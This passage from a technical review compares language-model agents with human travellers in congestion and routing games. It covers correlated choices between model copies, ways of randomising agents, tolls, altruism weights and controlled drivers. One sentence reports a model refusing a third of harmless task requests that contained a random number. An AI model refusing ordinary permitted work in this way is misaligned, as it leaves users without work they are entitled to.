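Whether copies of a model move together can also depend on how software describes the situation to them. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 17 agents moved around a circle. At each of 100 steps, every agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to move forward, move back or take no action. No one asked the agents to gather in one place. Some groups received six summary statistics of the other agents' positions, while other groups received a histogram of the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle.

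GPT-5.4 mini agents came together in all six runs at each of two step sizes when they read the summary, but never when they read a histogram. Claude agents showed the opposite pattern at the larger step size, coming together in every run with a histogram and in none with the summary. The summary omits some details that the histogram includes, so the groups received different information as well as different wording.

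To isolate the effect of wording, Ezaki and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 mini the same six numbers in running text and in a table for each of 48 fixed situations. The layout made no measurable difference in 27 situations but changed the model's choices considerably in some of the others. They did not test whether changing the layout alone can make a whole group coordinate.

Agents face no penalty for coming together on a circle, but they cause a jam when they crowd onto one of two roads. For routing, the reversal between models is the most important result, because a traffic message that keeps one model's agents apart may bring another's together. Similarly, in the two-road experiment, published travel times helped GPT-5.4 mini but not Claude Haiku 4.5.

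### Making copies differ

The most obvious remedy is to make each agent more random. Developers can raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Ballestero and colleagues found that this reduced agreement between copies, but people were still better at giving different answers than models at the highest temperature. Raising the temperature also made the models worse at giving the same answer, which matters for an agent that has to do both. A program can instead replace some of the agents' final choices with coin tosses. If it does so for half of all choices, independently for each agent, ρ falls to a quarter of its value. In a jam with a correlation of 0.9, that would shorten the average trip from 96 minutes to about 70.

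Asking the agents to randomise is less reliable. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested this with groups of four agents that each decided whether to take part in a task. The target share of participants was one third, and the group's loss was the squared difference between the actual share and the target. Four agents that each took part independently with probability one third would have an expected loss of 0.056.

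Each prompt could include an identifier, a long string of digits and letters unrelated to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly treated it as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of its possible range. When each agent had a different random identifier, this worked about as well as independent draws. When the four agents saw the same identifier, all four made the same choice in about nine groups out of ten, and the loss rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, compared with 0.11 if no agent ever took part.

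Different identifiers were not always enough, either. One common type begins with its creation time, so those created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Read as numbers, they were all far below one third, and more than 90% of agents took part. The agents no longer shared an identifier, but the matching digits biased all their choices in the same direction.

Ezaki and colleagues then told the agents to take part with probability one third, independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. Without any identifier, Sol took part only 3% of the time and Gemini never did.

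Private random numbers worked much better in this task. Sol, Gemini and GPT-6 Luna took part exactly when their number was below one third, in all 768 answers. The stated target probably made the rule obvious. In the Minority Game, where agents had no target, only 58% of the Pro agents' choices fitted the simplest rule, which is to choose one side if the number is below one half and the other if it is above. Chance would give 50%. Private numbers reduced the correlation between Pro agents when there were two or six of them, but not three, and did not restore their advantage. On the two servers, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

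An explicit rule can help a model that doesn't use the number on its own. When the prompt told agents to choose server B if their number was below 0.22 and server A otherwise, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. Finishing all eight every time would require coordinating the numbers, for example with a program that assigns exactly two agents to B. On the two roads, a program could create a 25:25 split by sending agents with odd numbers to one road and those with even numbers to the other, but the agents would then no longer be choosing their own routes.

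Mixing models removes only part of the correlation. If the correlation is 0.9 between copies of the same model and zero between different models, dividing the 50 drivers equally among models cuts the average trip from 96 minutes with one model to 78 with two and 67 with five. Real models are less independent than this, since GPT-6 Sol and Gemini models that saw the same identifiers made the same choice at least 91% of the time, compared with the 53% expected by chance. A mixture would work better if the models had opposite habits, as they did when only some drivers received the warning, but someone would have to measure those habits first.

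Giving copies different personalities is easier, but the evidence is not encouraging. Ballestero and colleagues assigned models the age, sex, occupation and other characteristics of their human participants. This brought the models' answers closer to people's, but the answers still varied much less than people's did. The drivers in the two-road game also had different temperaments, but the jams still occurred.

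### Are more capable models worse at this?

The studies disagree about whether stronger models crowd together more. The results of Mori and Johnson and of Chong and colleagues suggest that they do, while Ballestero and colleagues' figures for individual models mostly suggest the opposite. When the task was to give different answers, copies of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini agreed 11% to 14% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o and 42% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Size alone predicted performance poorly, since an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did better than one with 70 billion. On the two roads, reasoning shortened trips for GPT-5.4 mini and lengthened them for GPT-6 Luna.

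The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A more capable model draws the same conclusion from the same prompt more reliably, so its copies choose the same option when there are only two. When there are hundreds of possible answers, small random differences in a long chain of reasoning can lead the copies to different ones. Reliability also helps if each agent has its own random number and a clear rule for using it. But this does not explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model with minimal reasoning, used its random numbers in the two-server task while Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly ignored them in the Minority Game.

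None of these studies cleanly separates the effect of a model's capability from the effect of how many agents share it. In the Minority Game, six agents lost heavily when they all ran on Pro, but any six agents with a common rule might have lost heavily too. Chong and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a group of agents that all run on a mid-level model. If that group lost as much, the losses would come from sharing a model rather than from the model's capability.

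## Do language-model travellers choose routes as people do?

Transport researchers test new roads and policies in computer simulations, which need artificial travellers that react much as real ones would. Several groups now build these travellers from language models. Some of their studies compare the agents with people, and others compare them with an equilibrium. The two standards can conflict, because people in routing experiments are often close to equilibrium as a group while individuals keep changing routes for no clear gain.

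### What people do in the laboratory

In *Choice of Routes in Congested Traffic Networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009), groups of 18 people played 40 rounds on the Braess network and 40 on the same network without its bridge. Players kept what was left of a fixed sum after their travel costs, so the bridge reduced their earnings, yet they used it more as they gained experience. An average of 14.82 people used the bridge, well within the range of the GPT-4o groups, so the average trip must have cost at least 336 points, compared with 300 for an even split without the bridge. People therefore do produce Braess's paradox, though the effect is slightly weaker than the theory predicts.

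*Commuters Route Choice Behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) used two unequal roads and no bridge. The main road took 6 minutes plus 2 for each user, and the side road took 12 minutes plus 3 per user. At equilibrium, 12 of the 18 players take the main road and 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 minutes. Twelve groups played 200 rounds each. In six groups, players learned only their own travel times, while in the other six they learned the times on both roads.

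The average numbers on the two roads were very close to 12 and 6, but the daily numbers kept fluctuating until the last rounds, slightly less in the groups that saw the travel times on both roads. The more often people changed roads, the less they earned. Some tended to switch after a slow trip and others after a fast one, apparently because they expected the fast road to become crowded. The all-human groups of Ezaki and colleagues showed a similar mix.

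More information can also make people's trips longer. *An Experimental Study of the Online Information Paradox* (Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues, 2017) tested a network in which theory predicts that live traffic information raises everyone's travel costs. Twelve groups of 12 people played with and without information that arrived during the trip, while they could still change route. In 11 of the 12 groups, total cost was significantly higher with the information. Costs also varied less from round to round.

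### Agents that settle too well

The simplest test of artificial travellers is whether they reach equilibrium. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) had 40 agents, run on an unnamed language model, choose between two roads each day for 20 days. The first road took 20 minutes plus 3 per user, and the second took 40 minutes plus 1 per user. On the first day, all 40 agents took the first road, which was faster when empty, and each needed 140 minutes. By the sixth day, 15 agents were using the first road and 25 the second, and both roads took 65 minutes. The split then stayed the same.

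The agents' route choices match Wardrop equilibrium exactly, but the agents switch roads unrealistically little compared with Selten's participants, who were still changing roads after 200 rounds. Liu, Yang and Yin had no human data for this network, so their result shows that the agents can find an equilibrium but provides little evidence about whether they resemble commuters.

The prompts also helped the agents settle. They included an instruction to be reluctant to change and a reminder that other travellers were adjusting too. In a second game, about when to leave for work, agents that weren't told to be reluctant overreacted to delays and sometimes never settled.

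Sun and Li also treat equilibrium as the benchmark for ordinary traffic. Their method came close to it once a formula, rather than DeepSeek-V3.1, set the size of each day's changes. The method assumes that each traveller picks a route afresh every day, with probabilities set by the group's single agent, and does not try to imitate individual travellers. If two thirds of drivers take one road and the rest take another, this assumption implies that 44% switch roads from one day to the next, although the average traffic would be the same if no driver ever switched.

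### How the right average can hide the wrong behaviour

People fall between these extremes in the laboratory data used in *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024). One of the paper's five scenarios has the same two cost functions as Selten's experiment, but with 16 travellers. In equilibrium, about 68% of them take the main road. If everyone picked afresh each day with those odds, 44% would change roads from one day to the next. The curves that the researchers fitted to people's choices show about 30% changing when both roads had just taken the same time.

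Wang, Duan and colleagues built agents on GPT-4o and four other models to test whether they would behave like these people. Each prompt described a traveller's age, income, personality and attitude to risk. It also gave the previous day's travel times on both roads, how often the agent had taken each road, and a running average of past times that gave the newest a 20% weight. The researchers ran each scenario three times.

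In the simplest scenario, each of two identical roads takes 6 minutes plus 2 per user, so an even split gives everyone a trip of 22 minutes. The first two columns of figures below come from Wang, Duan and colleagues. The last column follows from them, by the same split into bias and variation as in the 50-agent game. With t for the time on road 1 on a given day,

average trip = 22 + [ (mean of t − 22)² + variance of t ] / 16

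| Travellers | Mean time on road 1 | Standard deviation | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.1 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 13.2 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 23.7 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.0 | 5.3 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 23.1 | 6.2 | 24.5 |
| Yi-medium | 26.7 | 5.0 | 24.9 |
| Coin tosses (theory) | 22.0 | 4.0 | 23.0 |

Of the five models, GPT-4o has the mean closest to equilibrium, only 1.3% away. But its agents took about 33 minutes per trip, 10 more than people did. The mean doesn't show how the agents swung from one road to the other, as was also true for the full-chat groups of Goodyear and colleagues. GPT-4o's travel times also varied about three times as much as people's in the other four scenarios.

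The fitted switching curves show why. Suppose 12 of the 16 travellers take one road, so that it takes 30 minutes and the other takes 14. If they are GPT-4o agents, about 71% of those on the slow road then switch, as do about 10% of those on the fast one. The next day only about four of them are on the formerly crowded road, so the jam has moved to the other road. People react more weakly and less consistently, which almost exactly balances the two roads. About 45% of those on the slow road switch, as do about 22% of those on the fast one, leaving seven or eight people on the formerly crowded road the next day.

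GPT-4o agents with different profiles mostly made similar choices when they had similar experiences, and Wang, Duan and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not necessarily make a more realistic traveller. The smaller models came closer to people's day-to-day variation but differed from people in how often they left each road. On unequal roads with an equilibrium split of 11 to 5, people left the main road 17% of the time and the side road 33% of the time when both had taken equally long. At that split, about two people leave each road per day, so the flows roughly balance. The larger Llama model's rates were 28% and 22%, so about three agents would leave the main road for each one that joined it, and the split could not last.

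The researchers also simulated 1,700 travellers on a larger network with five routes for each pair of places. To save money, they had each of 85 agents decide for 20 travellers. Travel times fell towards equilibrium but kept fluctuating somewhat. No human data existed for this network, so the researchers could compare the results only with equilibrium and other algorithms. The journal version, *Agentic Large Language Models for day-to-day route choices* (2025), claims only that the agents can "partially replicate human-like decision-making", which fits these results.

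### Students and models on the same network

In *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had people and language models play the same, more complicated game. Fifteen travellers start from two places. Nine choose between a local road and an expressway, and the other six choose between a different local road and the same expressway. The expressway takes 5 minutes when empty, compared with 15 for the local roads, but its travel time rises very steeply with traffic. Everyone makes four choices a day for 40 days. The players were five groups each of students, GPT-3.5 agents, GPT-4o agents and reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error.

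Seven travellers use the expressway at equilibrium, and trips average 16.0 minutes. Five use it at the social optimum, and trips average 14.1 minutes. The table's last two columns give the share of travellers who mostly kept to their route whatever the traffic, which the researchers call "status quo" behaviour.

| Travellers | Average trip (minutes) | Route changes per day | Status quo at the start | Status quo at the end |
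|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 0.71 | 51% | – |
| People | 18.0 | 0.78 | 40% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6 | 1.24 | 23% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.7 | 0.17 | 89% | 93% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents both had longer trips than people, for nearly opposite reasons. GPT-3.5 agents changed routes only about once every six days, so they were slow to leave a crowded road. GPT-4o agents changed routes more often than people and did not do so less over time. At the start, 39% of GPT-4o agents usually took whichever road had just been faster, compared with 23% of people. People became steadier with practice, and by the end only 12% of them still did this.

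A few very slow rounds account for part of the average trip time. If all 15 travellers take the expressway, each needs 239 minutes, and one such round per group would account for nearly a third of the difference between GPT-4o and people over the whole experiment. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report heavy congestion in the first rounds, when many agents chose the road that is fastest when empty. But the models still did worse than people in the last 40 rounds, when people scored 0.973, GPT-4o 0.925 and GPT-3.5 0.900 on a scale where 1 means the equilibrium traffic pattern.

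A gap of 0.05 between people and GPT-4o is substantial on this scale. Under the version of the formula that best fits the published figures, the social optimum would score about 0.96 for its similarity to the equilibrium, even though it has two fewer travellers on the expressway.

The researchers' tests of total travel time treat all 800 rounds per type of traveller as separate observations, even though only five groups of each type played. If all five GPT-4o groups had longer average trips than all five human groups, a test that treats each group as one observation would give a p-value of 0.008, which is still fairly convincing. The paper does not report each group's average.

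Wang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models learn from experience in a "human-like" way, because the models' travel times fell over the 40 days. This is weak evidence, since the reinforcement-learning agents' times also fell, and so would those of any method that gradually leaves jammed roads. The researchers also suggest that the models did badly because they have no physical experience of traffic, but the experiment doesn't test this. GPT-4o's overreaction to the last trip, which also appears on the two identical roads, would be enough to explain much of the result.

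### Giving agents human biases

Another approach is to look for known human biases in agents' choices. In *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play 3,000 travellers, 300 for each of ten profiles. The profiles included a cautious retired worker on the way to hospital and a video blogger who enjoys uncertainty. In most cases, an agent chose between two routes with the same average travel time, one more variable than the other. The agents' choices did not affect travel times, so the study tests their attitudes to risk and there is no equilibrium for them to reach.

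The researchers compared the agents with people through cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people facing risky options judge each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to what they expected. A gain of x minutes is worth x^α and a loss of x minutes −λ·x^β. Exponents below 1 mean each additional minute matters less than the one before, and a λ above 1 means losses weigh more than gains.

| Choices by | α | β | λ |
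|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agents | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.43 |
| People in an earlier survey | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.51 |

The two sets of values are very similar. When Han and colleagues used each set to predict people's choices in the earlier survey, GPT-5's values had a slightly smaller total error (0.068 compared with 0.081). But this test covers only four situations, and about 90% of GPT-5's error comes from one of them, where its values predicted a 44% share for one route and the actual share seems to have been about 27%.

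The agreement also depends on the mix of profiles. When every outcome was a gain, all retired workers chose the steadier route, and all college students and video bloggers chose the variable one, as their prompts had described them preferring. Half of the ten profiles were cautious, and 66% of all agents chose the steadier route in these cases. Replacing the retired workers with another group of thrill-seekers would have cut this to 56% and changed the estimate of α, so the overall figure depends as much on the researchers' choice of profiles as on GPT-5.

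In one pattern that was less directly built in, cautious agents chose the steadier route 90% of the time when every outcome meant arriving early, but only 56% of the time when the best outcome was arriving just on time. Prospect theory predicts such a shift, because people tend to take more risks to avoid losses. A simpler explanation is that the variable route was more likely to get the agent there on time in all five loss cases, so an agent choosing mainly for punctuality would have taken it anyway.

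Sun and Li found another bias in an example with one free road and one toll road. At first, 69% of simulated travellers took the toll road. After a second toll road opened that was slower and more expensive than the first, almost nobody used it, but the first toll road's share rose to 74%. Psychologists call this a decoy effect: an inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. A standard equilibrium model predicted no change. People show decoy effects in other settings, but Sun and Li had no data on people choosing between these roads. They present the result as a reason for further study rather than as a forecast.

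### Fitting agents to real people

Researchers can learn profiles from data instead of inventing them. In *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a GPT-4o counterpart to each of the 15 members of one student group from the expressway experiment. They fitted the agents on the first 80 rounds and tested them on the last 80.

Each agent's prompt contains a description of how the person it imitates makes decisions, along with that person's recent trips. The fitting phase revises this description without retraining the language model. After every round, a second GPT-4o agent checks which of the person's last eight choices the description fails to predict. It comments on each error, combines the comments into several possible revisions and tests them on the same eight choices. If the best revision beats the current description, the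 program merges it with a summary of the person's longer record, so that a few unusual days do not change the description too much.

The resulting descriptions can be very specific. One student took the local road 95% of the time in the first half of the game. That student's description mentions a past expressway trip of 72.8 minutes, the travel time when 11 people use the expressway, and presents the expressway as unreliable. In the second half, the student took the local road 99% of the time.

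| Method | Correct predictions of individual choices | Average error in the number on each road |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted descriptions | 65.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o with past trips but no description | 54.9% | 42.3% |
| Method of Wang, Duan and colleagues | 41.3% | 81.3% |

Fitting improved on plain GPT-4o's predictions for 12 of the 15 students. The earlier method of Wang, Duan and colleagues did worse here than guessing between the two roads, which would be right half the time. It failed almost completely for the two students who nearly always took the local road.

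Liu and colleagues did not compare the fitted agents with simpler rules, and at least one such rule does almost as well. It predicts that each student will always take the road they favoured in the first half of the game. Based on the paper's figures for how often each student took each road in each half, this rule would have been right 62% of the time, only three percentage points less than the fitted agents.

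Assuming that each person would repeat their previous choice would probably have predicted routes better than the agents did. Across all five student groups, people made four choices a day and changed routes only 0.78 times a day. If this group was typical, people repeated their last choice roughly three quarters to four fifths of the time. The agents had the record of recent trips, so they could have used this rule, but GPT-4o seems to have kept generating reasons to switch.

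Fitting also improved predictions of traffic much less than predictions about individuals. The average error in the number of travellers on each road fell by only about two percentage points, although a measure that gives large errors more weight fell by 21%. In these tests, the agents received the real traffic from earlier days. Liu and colleagues also had the agents react to traffic that the agents had created themselves, as in an actual simulation. They found that the trends resembled those of the students, with some delays and deviations, but gave no error figure.

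Another score compares how often a person and the matching agent switch routes after a slow trip and stay after a fast one. The fitted agents averaged 0.974 out of 1, compared with 0.945 for plain GPT-4o. Because the score depends only on the ratio between the two rates, a person who switches after 20% of slow trips and stays after 20% of fast ones would get a perfect score with an agent that does both every time.

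A planner already knows how people use today's roads and wants to know what they would do if the roads changed. The student data cannot test whether agents predict this, because the network stayed the same for all 160 rounds. An experiment like that of Rapoport and colleagues could, because the same people played with and without the bridge. Researchers could fit agents to the choices people made without the bridge, then check whether the agents predict who takes the bridge when it is available, and how quickly.

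## Can concern for others, tolls or route advice improve the outcome?

A planner can reduce congestion without changing the roads by changing what drivers care about, what they pay or what they know. Drivers could give some weight to the delay they cause others, pay tolls, or take advice from a route service. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from mathematics and simple learning programs. Researchers have tried only a few of them on language models.

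### A toll does the same as a weight on other people's delay

Suppose an agent minimises its own cost plus a fraction λ of the delay it causes others. On a link with latency function c and x users, including this agent, its presence raises the latency for the other x − 1 users from c(x − 1) to c(x). It therefore treats the link as costing

c(x) + λ · (x − 1) · [ c(x) − c(x − 1) ]

A selfish agent would treat the link the same way if it paid the second term as a toll. With λ = 1, this is the marginal-cost toll, which charges each user for all the delay it causes others. In a nonatomic game, the toll equals x times the slope of the latency function. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) notes that if everyone pays this toll, or everyone has λ = 1, the equilibrium is optimal on any network. In Pigou's example, drivers would count the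 narrow road as 2x instead of x, and would stop joining it once half of all drivers were on it.

In the Braess network that Goodyear and colleagues used, all 18 agents take the bridge in the bad equilibrium. An agent that leaves the bridge raises its own cost by 30 but saves each of the other 17 agents 10, because it stops using one of the two congestible links. If each agent weights the others' costs by λ relative to its own, it gains from leaving when 170λ is more than 30. The bad equilibrium is therefore no longer an equilibrium once λ exceeds about 0.18.

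At that point only a couple of agents leave. The table shows the equilibrium if all 18 agents have the same λ.

| λ | Agents on the bridge | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 344 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 331 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 311 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 300 |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 298 |

Agents must weigh others' delay at least two thirds as heavily as their own to bring the average delay back to 300, its level without the bridge.

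A fixed toll on the bridge also breaks the bad equilibrium once it exceeds 30. Any toll between 90 and 110 produces the social optimum, and above 110 nobody takes the bridge.

Different tolls can produce the same traffic but very different total costs for the agents. With four agents on the bridge route and seven on each outer route, a bridge toll of 95 brings the cost of the bridge route to 315, while the outer routes cost 320. Every agent is better off than at the toll-free cost of 360, even if the planner keeps the money. For the same traffic, marginal-cost tolls on the two congestible links would be 100 each, bringing every agent's total cost to 420. Agents would then be worse off than without tolls unless the planner returned the revenue.

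A toll that varies with traffic can also make traffic unstable while drivers are still learning. On two identical roads with latency proportional to traffic, the marginal-cost toll doubles every cost difference that drivers see. For agents that use multiplicative weights, this is equivalent to doubling the learning rate. A group with a = 3 would settle at an even split without the toll, but the toll would in effect raise a to 6, and each road's share of traffic would swing between 93% and 7%. Giving every agent λ = 1 would cause the same swings.

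Sun and Li's toll-road example comes closest to testing tolls on a language model. In their basic setting, the free road takes 45 minutes when empty, the toll road takes 30, and the toll is 30 Hong Kong dollars. Without the toll, selfish drivers would all take the faster road and need 41 minutes. With it, 69% of the simulated travellers took that road. The study's latency formula then gives an average of 36.4 minutes, within a tenth of a minute of the optimum. But a single agent chose the percentages for all travellers, so the example doesn't show how separate agents would react to a toll.

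### When altruism makes things worse

In nonatomic games, even partial altruism limits the damage when everyone shares it. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, proved that if everyone's λ is at least some positive number, the price of anarchy is at most 1 divided by that number on every network, for a very broad class of latency functions. For selfish drivers, the price of anarchy has no such limit and keeps rising as latencies get steeper. For linear latencies the limit is 4/(3 + 2λ − λ²), which falls from 4/3 at λ = 0 to 1.07 at λ = 0.5. A network of two roads reaches this limit when the narrow road takes x hours and the wide one always takes 1 + λ hours, because all drivers still choose the narrow road.

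In atomic games, concern for others makes the worst case worse. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) credit Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues with the exact bound for affine latencies, (5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*.

| Limit on total cost relative to the optimum | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonatomic, any network | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Atomic, worst equilibrium, any network | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
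| Atomic, worst pure equilibrium, parallel links | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Atomic, best equilibrium, any network | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

The last row gives the limits that Chen and colleagues proved. For selfish agents, the limit of 1.6 mentioned earlier is stronger.

They explain that switching routes can affect many other agents, so an altruistic agent has more reasons not to switch. More traffic patterns then count as stable, including some very good and some very bad ones.

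The four-agent network from the discussion of worst cases shows how this happens. In its bad equilibrium, every agent takes a detour. The group can escape if the agent going from U to V switches to the direct link, which leaves its own travel time unchanged. But the switch initially adds a minute to two other agents' trips and takes a minute off a third's. With any positive λ, the agent therefore refuses to switch, and so does the agent going from U to W. The other two agents remain indifferent to switching, so the group can still escape, but altruism has ruled out two of the four switches that could start the escape.

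Marginal-cost tolls are equivalent to altruism, so they have the same problem. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) calculates how well different tolls protect against the worst equilibrium.

| Toll | Affine latencies | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 268 |
| Marginal-cost | 3.00 | 391 |
| Best fixed toll for each link | 2.15 | 89 |
| Best toll that varies with traffic | 2.01 | 55 |

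The last two tolls depend only on the link's own latency function, so a planner can set them without knowing the rest of the network or where drivers are going.

These are limits over all possible networks. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that the marginal-cost toll always makes at least one equilibrium optimal, and that earlier work found the toll becomes optimal on a fixed network as the number of agents grows. In the Braess network with 18 agents and λ = 1, every pure equilibrium is optimal, so the warning doesn't apply there.

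Altruism can also do harm if only some drivers are altruistic. Suppose half of the drivers are selfish, the other half are altruists with λ = 1, and there are three roads. Road A's travel time is proportional to its traffic and is one hour when half of all drivers use it. Road B always takes one hour and is open only to the selfish drivers. Road C always takes just under two hours and is open only to the altruists.

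If the altruists behaved selfishly, they would take A, the others would take B, and everyone would need an hour. As altruists, they count A as two hours, one for their own trip and one for the delay they cause others, so they take C. Selfish drivers from B then move to A until it takes an hour again. Each altruist's trip is almost an hour longer, and no one else's is shorter.

Total travel time rises by almost half, the most that Brown found possible on series-parallel networks with affine latencies. The limit is highest when exactly half of the drivers are altruistic, and for polynomial latencies of degree p it is a factor of 1 + p/2. The example depends on drivers having different roads available. Earlier work showed that adding altruists never increases total travel time on parallel roads that everyone can use.

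### Do language models give weight to others?

None of the routing experiments has measured λ for language models. The closest evidence comes from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, in which Jiayi Yao, Cong Chen and Baosen Zhang ran Gemini Pro agents in two games that don't involve routing. In one, agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. In the other, Cournot competition, each agent chooses how much to produce, and higher total output lowers everyone's profit per unit. As in Braess's paradox, selfish agents in both games end up worse off than they could be if they cooperated.

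The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. When told to maximise their profit in the current round only, they moved to the Nash equilibrium. When given a goal over many rounds but no further advice, they changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. When the prompt did not state the number of rounds, play became unstable.

In the bidding game, the agents cooperated after a much more explicit prompt. It explained that everyone would profit if all agents lowered their bids together, and advised them to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids from others and punish high ones. Two agents that valued the capacity at 2 would each bid 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium and make a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each would make 0.9, and the agents moved towards such low bids. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy,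 but gives less evidence about whether it would think of one.

Yao and colleagues also estimated the weight that agents gave to each other's profits, which is equivalent to λ. In a production game with two agents, each agent produces 5 units at the Nash equilibrium, but the best joint outcome is for each to produce 3.75.

| Moment in the game | Agent's output | Other agent's output | Estimated weight |
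|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Round 2, first concession | 4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Round 5, both cooperate | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Round 6, after a forced betrayal | 5 | 5.625 | 0 |
| Round 9 of 10 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.6 |

Round 6 comes from a separate test in which the researchers made the other agent raise its output. In the last round of ten, an agent chose its most profitable output, which gives a weight of 0.

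A weight of 1 would be more than enough to break the bad equilibrium on the bridge. But the weight disappears after one betrayal and again near the end of the game, which looks more like reciprocity than concern for others. The estimates are also rough, because the model used to produce them has a second unknown, a dislike of unequal outputs, and a single choice per round cannot determine both.

Reciprocity would be harder to sustain among 18 drivers. An agent can retaliate against a selfish driver only by also taking the bridge, which slows drivers who cooperated as well. Agents would also need to know what each driver chose. When Yao and colleagues showed agents only the total of everyone's choices, the agents behaved erratically, even though the total was all they needed to work out their profits.

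Routing experiments could measure concern for others directly. In the Braess network, an agent with λ = 1 should leave the bridge route when more than 11 agents use the link R–D, and should switch from O-L-D to the bridge route when fewer than 10 do. An agent that avoids the bridge by mistake has no reason to follow this pattern.

### Writing the weight into the agents' decisions

Developers could also build the weight in. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, propose a rule for agents that share a limited resource, such as a number of permitted requests to a service. Each of n agents chooses a demand. If the total demand exceeds the capacity C, everyone bears an equal share of a penalty, which is β for every unit of excess. An agent's reward is

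own demand − (β/n) · excess

and with a social weight w, the agent maximises

(1 − w) · own reward + w · average reward of all agents

When the resource is overloaded, one more unit of demand changes the agent's own reward by 1 − β/n and the average reward by (1 − β)/n. Combining the two with their weights shows that the agent has no reason to ask for more once

w ≥ (n − β)/(n − 1)

With five agents, the threshold for w is 0.85 when β = 1.6 and 0.5 when β = 3. It approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, mostly because the rule uses the average reward, which gives each of the other agents a weight of only w/n. A threshold near 1 therefore does not necessarily mean that large groups need almost perfect altruism. On the earlier scale, the two thresholds are λ = 0.53 and λ = 0.17, and for very large groups λ approaches 1/β. On the bridge, the λ of 0.18 that breaks the bad equilibrium corresponds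 to a w of 0.79.

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the method with five small open models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in episodes of 20 steps with a capacity of 20. They raised w from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. With β = 1.6, demand exceeded capacity most of the time when w was low, and the sharpest improvement came near w = 0.85. Some models improved gradually and others almost all at once. With β = 3, which they tried only on Phi-3.5-mini, overload persisted when w was below 0.5 and disappeared at 0.5 and above.

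The test reveals little about the models, because they only proposed possible demands. A formula scored the proposals and the highest-scoring one was selected, so replacing the models with a random number generator would probably have produced a similar threshold. Unlike the formula in the proof, this one divides an agent's demand by the largest demand allowed and the group's welfare by a reference value such as the capacity. If the largest demand were 10 and the reference value 20, for example, the threshold would be 0.77 for β = 1.6 and 0.5 for β = 3, and would not depend on the number of agents. A better test would state the weight in the prompt and let the model choose the demand.

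Even a perfect rule of this kind would not have prevented the jams on two identical roads. At a split of 47 to 3, one agent switching alone from the crowded road would save itself 68.8 minutes and the others about 69 minutes in total, so both selfish and altruistic agents would have reason to switch. The agents stayed because they wrongly expected the other road to fill up, and caring more about other drivers would not have corrected that forecast.

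### Controlling some of the drivers

In Stackelberg routing, a planner chooses the routes of some drivers, and the rest then choose selfishly. The planner has to predict how the others will react. In Pigou's example, a planner who controls half the drivers can reach the social optimum by sending them all to the wide road and leaving the narrow one to the rest.

A simpler strategy, SCALE, splits the controlled drivers among the routes in the same proportions as the optimal traffic pattern. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) derives limits on the price of anarchy under SCALE when self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. SCALE does less well in Pigou's example. When it controls half the drivers, it sends a quarter of all drivers to each road, and the selfish half then takes the narrow one. The average trip takes 49 minutes, compared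 with 45 at the optimum and 60 without control.

On the Braess network, the planner should keep the controlled agents off the bridge until enough have left.

| Controlled agents, out of 18 | Cost of a controlled agent | Cost of a free agent | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 360 | 360 |
| 2 | 380 | 340 | 344 |
| 6 | 360 | 300 | 320 |
| 14 | 320 | 220 | 298 |

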